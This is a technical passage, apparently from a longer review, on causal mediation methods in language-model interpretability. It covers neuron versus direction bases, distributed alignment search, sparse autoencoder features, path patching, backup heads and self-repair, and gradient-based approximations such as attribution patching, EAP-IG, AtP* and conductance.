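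The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). If so, how sparse a set of mediators looks depends on whether the analyst counts neurons or directions.

Suppose that two neurons, a and b, both go from 0 to 1 when the subject of a sentence changes from singular to plural, and that the output is Y = a + b. The total effect is 2. Patching either neuron alone gives an effect of 1, so the mediator set contains both. We can also describe the same activations by u = (a + b)/√2 and w = (a − b)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The change of input then moves u from 0 to √2 and leaves w at 0. Since Y = √2·u, patching u alone gives the whole effect of 2, so the same network now has one mediator instead of two. Conversely, a variable stored in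 neuron a alone has one mediator in the neuron basis and two in the rotated basis.

The architecture sometimes gives a reason to prefer one set of axes. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the computation. The MLP's output is a linear mixture of those neurons, and there is no comparable reason to prefer its coordinates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) compared the two in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentences. Mediator sets made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets made of output coordinates. Earlier comparisons had treated the output coordinates as the "neurons", which made neuron-based mediator sets look much less sparse than they are.

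### Directions and subspaces

Patching a direction replaces one component of an activation and leaves the rest alone. If **v** is a vector of length 1, and **act**(A) and **act**(B) are a unit's activations on inputs A and B, patching from A into B gives

**act**(B) + (**v** · **act**(A) − **v** · **act**(B)) **v**.

The bracket is the difference between the two activations along **v**. A subspace of several dimensions works the same way, with one such term for each of several perpendicular directions.

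Because there are infinitely many directions, researchers find them by optimisation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), in 2023. The analyst proposes a variable that the network might compute, then chooses a location and a number of dimensions. DAS starts from an arbitrary direction, patches along it for many pairs of inputs, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the output changes as expected if the direction encodes the proposed variable. The network's weights stay fixed. The analyst then tests the direction on new pairs, often by measuring interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the expected answer.

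Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*) applied DAS to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The proposed variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second. They patched between "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, so the total effect is close to zero. But if only the position signal is patched, it contradicts the order of the names in the prompt, and the model should answer "John". Patching one direction in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token, flipped the answer in 74.8% of cases, while patching the whole stream there flipped it in 54.8%.

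DAS requires a hypothesis and suitable pairs of inputs, so it can miss variables that nobody proposed. Linear directions can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, for example in the length of a vector. A search can also find a direction that the network does not normally use.

### Can patching a subspace create a mediator?

Makelov and colleagues argue that it can, and illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The three hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. In normal use, h₃ alone determines the output, because h₁ is not connected to the output and h₂ is connected but always 0. The table shows the result of patching from x = 5 into x = 1.

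| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching the first diagonal direction has the same effect as patching h₃, although h₁ and h₂ together carry nothing to the output. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to push h₂ away from zero, which no real input does. The second diagonal direction has an effect of −4, which cancels the +4 of the first. One can say either that the patch activates a dormant pathway or that the two units contain a pair of mediators whose effects always cancel.

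MLPs leave plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%, so most of the effect had depended on that part. By contrast, the residual-stream direction barely changed under this test, going from a reduction of 140.7% to one of 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

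In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so even a good direction can partly overlap with these. They apply the removal test to h₃ itself in the toy network. The part of h₃ that can reach the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. The test would therefore classify h₃ as an illusion, even though it is obviously the correct unit.

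That number depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5. The same happens with the diagonal direction, because only one direction can reach the network's single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the removal test works. In GPT-2 small, where 768 dimensions reach the residual stream, the test can distinguish between directions.

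Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. A fall in logit difference can look large when behaviour has hardly changed. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. But interchange accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it misses contributions that are too small to change the answer by themselves. In their own experiments, no single head in layer 8 scored above about 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which both groups agree carry the position signal. Those two heads together scored below 20%, and the full score required all the heads in the layer. A score of 4% therefore doesn't rule out a real contribution.

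In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained on, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 70% accuracy for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a direction counts as a mediator if its effect normally cancels within the same component. For mediation analysis, the practical question is whether the component carries the effect of the input change, and patching the whole component answers it. If the whole component has no effect, it does not carry the effect of the input change, even if a direction within it has a large effect on its own.

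### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a ready-made list of directions, so the analyst needs no hypothesis about the task. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite an activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

**x** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**.

The vectors **d** are the learned directions, called features. Each f measures how active its feature is, and most are zero for any given input. The term **b** is a constant, and the error **ε** is the part of **x** that the SAE fails to reconstruct. To patch a feature, one changes its f to the value from the other input and leaves every other term unchanged.

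Samuel Marks and colleagues used SAE features in this way to build sparse feature circuits, which consist of features and the connections between them. They also treat the SAE's reconstruction error at each location as a unit. If they dropped it, the network would run on an imperfect copy of its activations, and the output could change before anyone patched a feature. Keeping the error preserves the computation, but any effect that passes through it is attributed to a unit nobody can interpret.

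Using SAE features requires training an SAE for each location in each model, though published collections exist for some models. A trained SAE may split one concept into several features, or a specific feature may absorb some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not respond to one such word because another feature already represents that word. Patching the general feature then misses part of the effect. SAEs are also trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, not to find features that influence the output, so researchers still have to measure each feature's effect.

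### Connections between units

An analyst can treat the connection between two units as a mediator to test whether one acts through the other. Both units can be mediators even if neither acts through the other. A path-specific effect is the effect carried along one chosen route while every other route keeps its clean values. Suppose that A = X, B = 2A and Y = A + B, and X goes from 0 to 1. Patching A changes the output Y by 3, of which 2 comes through B and 1 comes directly from A.

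Path patching measures such effects in a network. To test the connection from one head (the sender) to a later one (the receiver), one can proceed as follows:

1. Run the clean input and store every unit's value.
2. Run the corrupted input and store the sender's output.
3. Run the clean input with the sender's corrupted output, holding all other units between the two heads at their clean values. Record the receiver's output.
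4. Run the clean input again, overwrite only the receiver with the value from step 3, and compare the final output with that of step 1.

The receiver thus gets the sender's corrupted value, while the rest of the network gets the clean one. Researchers cannot arrange this in a study of people. In the earlier example of the programme for bipolar disorder, a patient has only one level of symptom management, which affects both use of services and quality of life.

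The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of units. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of MLP neurons in different layers, so researchers usually select units first and test only the connections between them. They must also decide whether a connection includes routes through intermediate units. Arora and colleagues compared both options for the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in each agreement task. Counting only direct influence gave better circuits, which preserved more than 80% of the model's behaviour with about 100,000 connections, although this method can miss influence that passes through a third unit.

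### The 2026 case for neurons

Researchers turned to directions and SAE features largely because they believed that individual neurons mixed too many features to be useful. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which examined over 100 features in seven language models, had already found that early layers represented features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single contextual feature.

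Arora and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about mediators. They ranked units by RelP, a gradient-based estimate of each unit's effect, on 300 pairs of agreement sentences, and tested the highest-ranked units on 40 new pairs. About 200 MLP neurons were enough, counting the same neuron at different token positions separately. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when they set every other MLP neuron to its average, and lost nearly all of it when they set only those 200 to their averages. SAE features gave no clear advantage in sparsity, even though the circuits could include SAE error terms. The result covers one family of simple sentences and particular collections of SAEs, although tests on two Gemma models supported it.

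Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. However, they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

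In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader claim about what neurons mean, rather than how many of them carry an effect. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In extracts quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out into related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

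Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tools and the standard for a single meaning both changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

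In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The same neuron could still have different roles on different inputs, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits series, describes neurons as polysemantic in this way.

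A neuron with a clear meaning is not necessarily a mediator. Wu and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 XL in which neurons whose activity closely tracked a concept had little or no effect on tasks that used it. If a variable is spread over 200 neurons, a direction would describe it more compactly, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. For neurons with several roles, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) proposes a smaller unit, a range of a neuron's activation values. Intervening only within the range linked to a concept changed that concept and damaged others much less than masking the whole neuron did.

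## What happens when mediators interact or back each other up?

Patching a single unit measures that unit's effect while the rest of the network still responds to the original input. If two units can do the same job, or one works only in combination with the other, each one's effect depends on the state of the other. Scoring units one at a time can then miss important units or count the same effect twice.

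### OR and AND

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, carry the whole effect of an input change. The output is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. In the OR case, the output is 1 if at least one head has its clean value. In the AND case, it is 1 only if both do.

| Patch | Change in output, OR | Change in output, AND |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A or B alone in a clean run | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupt both in a clean run | −1 | −1 |
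| Restore A or B alone in a corrupted run | +1 | 0 |
| Restore both in a corrupted run | +1 | +1 |

As described earlier, noising misses an OR pair and denoising misses an AND pair. The effects of noising each head separately also add up to the wrong total. The sum is a loss of 0 for OR and 2 for AND, but corrupting both heads together causes a loss of 1 in either case.

Heimersheim and Nanda give redundant backup heads as a real example of OR, and a head that relies on an earlier head as an example of AND. Running both directions finds A and B in either case, but it does not work for every arrangement. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of three heads are clean, and 0 otherwise. Corrupting one head in the clean run leaves two clean, so the output stays 1. Restoring one head in the corrupted run leaves only one clean, so the output stays 0. Neither direction finds any of the three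 heads.

### What the effect of one unit contains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues split a unit's noising effect into the sum of its denoising effect and an interaction, the mediated interactive effect defined earlier. They count the noising and denoising effects as positive when the unit's clean value raises the outcome. For head A, the noising effect is therefore 0 = 1 − 1 in the OR case and 1 = 0 + 1 in the AND case. Interaction can arise for any unit in a transformer, because later nonlinear layers combine the unit's patched value with information that bypasses the unit.

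Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these terms on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. The signs mostly matched the roles that Kevin Wang and colleagues assigned to 26 heads in their 2022 map of the IOI circuit.

| Type of head | Example | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the right name | layer 9, head 9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
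| Helps detect the repeated name | layer 5, head 5 | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 |
| Works against the right name | layer 10, head 7 | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4 and 12 by denoising, but between 15 and 128 by noising. Denoising effects also varied widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of the mean.

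Making the prompts more similar reduces the interaction, but it may also hide relevant units. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, dropped out of the top 26 under noising.

### Interactions between particular heads

The interaction in the table is between one head and everything that bypasses it. Finding which heads depend on each other requires patching them jointly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two heads as their joint noising effect minus the sum of their separate noising effects. This equals the change in one head's effect when the other is already noised. It is +1 in the OR case (1 − 0 − 0) and −1 in the AND case (1 − 1 − 1).

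For a larger group, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million of these terms, and none of them can be calculated from the separate effects alone. The IOI measurements use logit differences rather than the ratio scale that made the gap between summed and joint neuron effects hard to interpret in the gender-bias study.

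All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name had negative cross-interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This is consistent with an AND relationship, since the S-inhibition heads use the signal from the earlier heads. The two heads that reduce support for the correct name also depend on S-inhibition. Removing one S-inhibition head, head 6 of layer 8, roughly halves their effects, from 1.25 to 0.62 and from 0.83 to 0.41.

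In the Greater-than task, the early MLPs mostly form a chain in which each relies on earlier ones, but the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 can partly make up for each other's removal. Removing them separately lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and 0.517, and removing both together lowers it by 1.107.

The largest discrepancy appeared when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the entire IOI circuit. This lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from removing all 144 heads. The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is present. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because they then push towards the wrong name.

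Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A large value indicates that a unit's importance depends on the prompt or on other units. They acknowledge that fully controlling for interactions would require a search over all combinations, which is infeasible in current models. Grouping heads by function could reduce the search.

They also warn against relying on benchmarks built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into transformer weights. They found practically no interaction for any unit in 99 of 129 such models, so a method that recovers the right units in these models may still fail in a trained network.

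### How statisticians treat several mediators

A treatment can also act on patients through several mediators at once. Benkeser (2020), in *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators*, develops estimators for a decomposition that Vansteelandt and Daniel proposed in 2017. For two mediators, M₁ and M₂, it splits the total effect into four parts:

- the direct effect, from switching the treatment while the mediators keep the joint distribution they have without it;
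- the effect through M₁, from switching the distribution of M₁ in treated people while that of M₂ stays at its untreated state;
- the effect through M₂, from then switching the distribution of M₂ as well;
- the covariant effect, which arises if the treatment changes how the two mediators vary together.

These are interventional effects, so they avoid the untestable assumption behind natural effects. The four parts always sum to the total effect, even if nobody knows whether one mediator influences the other.

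For a single pair of prompts, heads A and B each have one value per input, so there is no covariant effect. In the OR case, if A is M₁, corrupting A changes nothing and then corrupting B lowers the output by 1. The decomposition therefore assigns the whole effect to whichever head the analyst labels M₂. In the AND case, it assigns the whole effect to M₁. The shares add up to the correct total, but one mediator's share includes the interaction, whereas the cross-interaction reports it separately.

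The interventional effect through M₁ holds the distribution of M₂ fixed. Ordinary patching lets every later unit change in response, so if corrupting one head makes a later one more active, the measured effect includes that increase.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and found eight "backup" heads whose direct effect on the logit difference then exceeded a 2% threshold. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups compensate. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

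Part of the repair comes from heads that normally suppress the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to the two negative heads, which suppress a name that earlier heads already promote. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads suppress that name less.

The backup heads don't all respond the same way when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing them changed the effects of three of the four most similar backups by at most 0.02. Another backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Across all eight heads, the changes sum to 1.06, over half of which comes from the head that had harmed the task. The total is close to the rise of 1.11 that Gong and colleagues measured, but the comparison is rough because one group measured the effect of removing each head and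 the other measured direct contributions.

Later studies found similar compensation in other models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training that Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause.

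Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to a logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the output.

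One cause of this compensation was that the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard the number as only indicative. Another cause was a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output, which differed from prompt to prompt.

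Two studies show how much compensation varies. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 large. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which other heads and MLPs collectively supplied 0.51. Repair also occurred in a smaller model when the researchers damaged retrieval heads by storing their weights at low precision instead of removing them.

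### Does removal activate the backups?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" units are already active and working against the signal before another unit fails, rather than switching on when it does. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53–57% of the total effect. They then moved these neurons in steps from their clean value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each step.

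The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the damage, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction to the signal. If a unit had switched on at some level of damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Magnification by the final division explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, though the tasks and measures differ.

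Parts of a network often oppose each other even without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this pattern cannot explain the IOI backups. But Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the IOI circuit and found that seven followed the proportional rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

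If the proportional account is right, an analyst could detect many compensating units before removing anything, but the account would not help find a unit that does nothing until another fails. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single units in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a unit from an irrelevant one.

### Causes that single tests miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these failures to the counterfactual idea of a cause, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it, the bottle still breaks when either rock alone is taken away, so neither counts as a cause. This is the OR case, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would otherwise have broken the bottle,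 they call it preemption. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption.

Mueller argues that missing some units in exchange for a faster search could bias an explanation as well as make it less complete, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The fact that effects in networks are matters of degree does not fully solve this problem, because analysts usually keep only the units whose effects exceed a threshold.

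Mueller also points out that A can cause B, and B can cause C, without A causing C. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Likewise, a unit may strongly affect another unit that matters for the output without affecting the output itself. Mueller tested this on a feature that continues number sequences in the small model Pythia 70M. Measuring effects on that feature's activity revealed earlier features for single numbers and increasing sequences that were missing from the circuit for the model's output.

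We don't yet know how often testing one component at a time misses a cause completely. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components usually add to each other's effects. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classified some connections in the IOI circuit as OR and others as AND or additive.

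*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how the choice of outcome can make additive effects look redundant. It studies models that answer questions about images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of these cases no single head's removal changed the answer. Removing individual heads still lowered the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so a continuous measure would have detected their effects.

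Joint interventions are the natural reply to Mueller, and they work well when the analyst already knows which heads to remove first. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of heads and rank every other head by how much its effect grows. In the OR case, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone, so B's effect grows by 1. With the three name movers as the known set, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not simply detecting heads that respond to any damage.

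Results beyond this circuit are weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In eight other models, the heads it selected explained the response to removal better than random heads did, and in five of the eight they also explained it better than the next-strongest induction heads.

The method also requires a first set of heads to remove. Under preemption, the analyst can usually find one, because compensation is incomplete and removing the main head still has some effect. In the pure OR case, noising single heads reveals none, although denoising would. When any two of three heads are enough, neither noising nor denoising a single head has an effect, so the analyst has to test pairs. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples of heads and about 679 million pairs of MLP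 neurons. Mueller suggests greedy search, which adds one unit at a time, as a reasonable compromise, but it needs a first unit with a visible effect, which the two-out-of-three case lacks.

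## How are the effects of thousands of units estimated cheaply?

Exact patching takes a separate run for every unit and pair of inputs, which adds up to a great deal of computation when the units are connections or neurons. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. This is more than the 9,504 connections between heads given earlier, because it includes the MLPs, the embeddings and the output, and gives each head three separate inputs. Exact scores take two forward passes (runs from input to output) per connection and sample, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026). For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs of prompts, that is about 65 million passes, or half as many if the clean runs are reused. Patching neurons can take even more runs, since a prompt of 1,024 tokens in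 Chinchilla 70B involves 2.7 billion neurons, counting each token position separately, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a cheap substitute. Let F(m) be the output measure when the network runs on the clean input with one unit set to m. If the unit's value is m₀ on the clean input and m₁ on the corrupted one, its natural indirect effect is F(m₁) − F(m₀). A first-order Taylor approximation replaces the curve F with its tangent line at m₀:

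F(m₁) ≈ F(m₀) + (m₁ − m₀) · F′(m₀),

so the estimated effect is

(m₁ − m₀) · F′(m₀).

The estimated effect of a unit is the change in its value times the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that value. If the unit is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the estimate is the sum of each coordinate's change times its derivative.

Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, reduces the computation needed. One backward pass, from the output to the input, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every unit. Two forward passes give the units' clean and corrupted values. Estimating the effects of all units therefore takes three passes per pair of prompts, however many units the network has.

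In the worked example from the first section, Y = X + 2M + 3XM, the derivative with respect to M is 2 + 3X. On the clean input, where X = 0, the estimate is 1 · 2 = 2, which exactly matches the natural indirect effect. On the corrupted input, where X = 1, the estimate for restoring M is −1 · 5 = −5, which exactly matches the denoising effect. Interaction between the cause and the mediator causes no error by itself, because Y is linear in M when X is fixed. Errors arise when the output is a nonlinear function of the unit being patched.

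*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied attribution patching to every connection and called this edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to a unit v is the sum of the outputs of earlier units, so a change in what v receives from one of them, u, changes v's input by the same amount. All connections into v therefore share one gradient, taken with respect to v's input, which the backward pass already computes. The score of the connection from u to v is the change in u's output times this gradient. For 1,000 pairs of prompts, EAP needs 3,000 passes instead of tens of millions.

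### When the gradient is zero

Suppose the output is Y = min(m, 1), where m is a unit's activation, so Y rises with m up to 1 and then stays flat. On the clean input m is 3, and on the corrupted input it is 0. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the gradient at m = 3 is zero because the curve is flat there, so attribution patching estimates that the unit has no effect.

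| Method | Gradient used | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | none | −1 |
| Gradient on the clean input | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on the corrupted input | 1 | −3 |
| Average of those two gradients | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| Average over 5 points on the path | 1/5 | −0.6 |
| Average over the whole path | 1/3 | −1 |

Attention heads often saturate in this way. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one word, small changes hardly alter the weights, although a large change could redirect them completely. The choice of outcome can also produce zero gradients. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the patched output distribution differs from the normal one. It is zero before any patch and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero for every unit.

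Hanna and colleagues address both problems with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input words. They blend the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions by mixing their token embeddings, run the network on each blend, and average the gradients:

score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (1/m) Σₖ gradient at blend k.

Here m is the number of blends. Five were enough in tests on GPT-2 small, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. Averaging only the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs did almost as well. EAP-IG was slightly better on just one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement.

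Blending the inputs changes more than the unit under study, which matters when cause and mediator interact. In the worked example, a blend that is a fraction α of the way to the corrupted input has X = α, so the gradient is 2 + 3α. The EAP-IG score is the average of this gradient over the path, 3.5, which is halfway between the natural indirect effect of 2 and the total indirect effect of 5. A variant by Samuel Marks and colleagues blends the activations instead. If the input stays clean while only M moves, the gradient is always 2, so the estimate exactly matches the natural indirect effect. This variant is slower because it must go through the network layer by layer.

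### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues tried to reduce false negatives, which are units with large effects that attribution patching misses. They were less concerned about false positives, because an analyst can test the highest-ranked units by exact patching and drop those that fail. Their improved method, AtP*, adds two corrections to attribution patching.

One correction in AtP* deals with saturated attention. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones. AtP* recomputes these weights exactly with the patched query or key instead of approximating them. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them, so it treats only the rest of the network as linear. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

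The other correction, GradDrop, deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, which keeps the average well above zero.

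In Pythia-12B, the query and key correction produced most of the improvement for attention units on a factual prompt. GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected when direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this form of cancellation cannot explain why its effect was underestimated.

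Cancellation depends on the prompt, so it tends to matter less in an average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and only the query and key correction for attention units. They compared rankings but did not test how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones.

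To check for units that AtP* still misses, the AtP* paper patches random subsets of the low-ranked units. Comparing the results for subsets with and without a given unit gives an upper confidence limit on that unit's effect. This assumes that effects roughly add up, so the check could miss redundant units like those in the previous section.

### Conductance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG weights its gradients wrongly. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), uses the same path between the two inputs, here from corrupted to clean. Let mₖ be a unit's value after k of K equal steps along the path, and let gₖ be the gradient of the output measure at that point.

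| Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|
| (m_K − m₀) · (1/K) · Σₖ gₖ | Σₖ gₖ · (mₖ₊₁ − mₖ) |

Both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. Integrated gradients gives every step the same weight, as if the unit moved at a constant speed. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the distance the unit moved in that step. If the unit moves at a constant speed, as in the saturation example, the two scores are equal.

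Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, branches with larger patching effects also have larger conductance, with both measured in absolute value. Their counterexample shows that integrated gradients can reverse this order. In it, the input x goes from 0 to 3, and the output is the sum of two branches. The unit in branch A moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three successive intervals of x, where the gradient is 1, 0 and 1 respectively. The unit in branch B moves steadily from 0 to 3, with a constant gradient of 1/3.

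| | True effect | Conductance | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 · 2/3 = 10/9 |
| Branch B | 1 | 1 | 3 · 1/3 = 1 |

Branch A moves most while its gradient is zero. Integrated gradients spreads that movement evenly over the path, so A wrongly comes out ahead of B. (The printed proof gives 10/3 and 3 because it drops a factor of 1/3 from both scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

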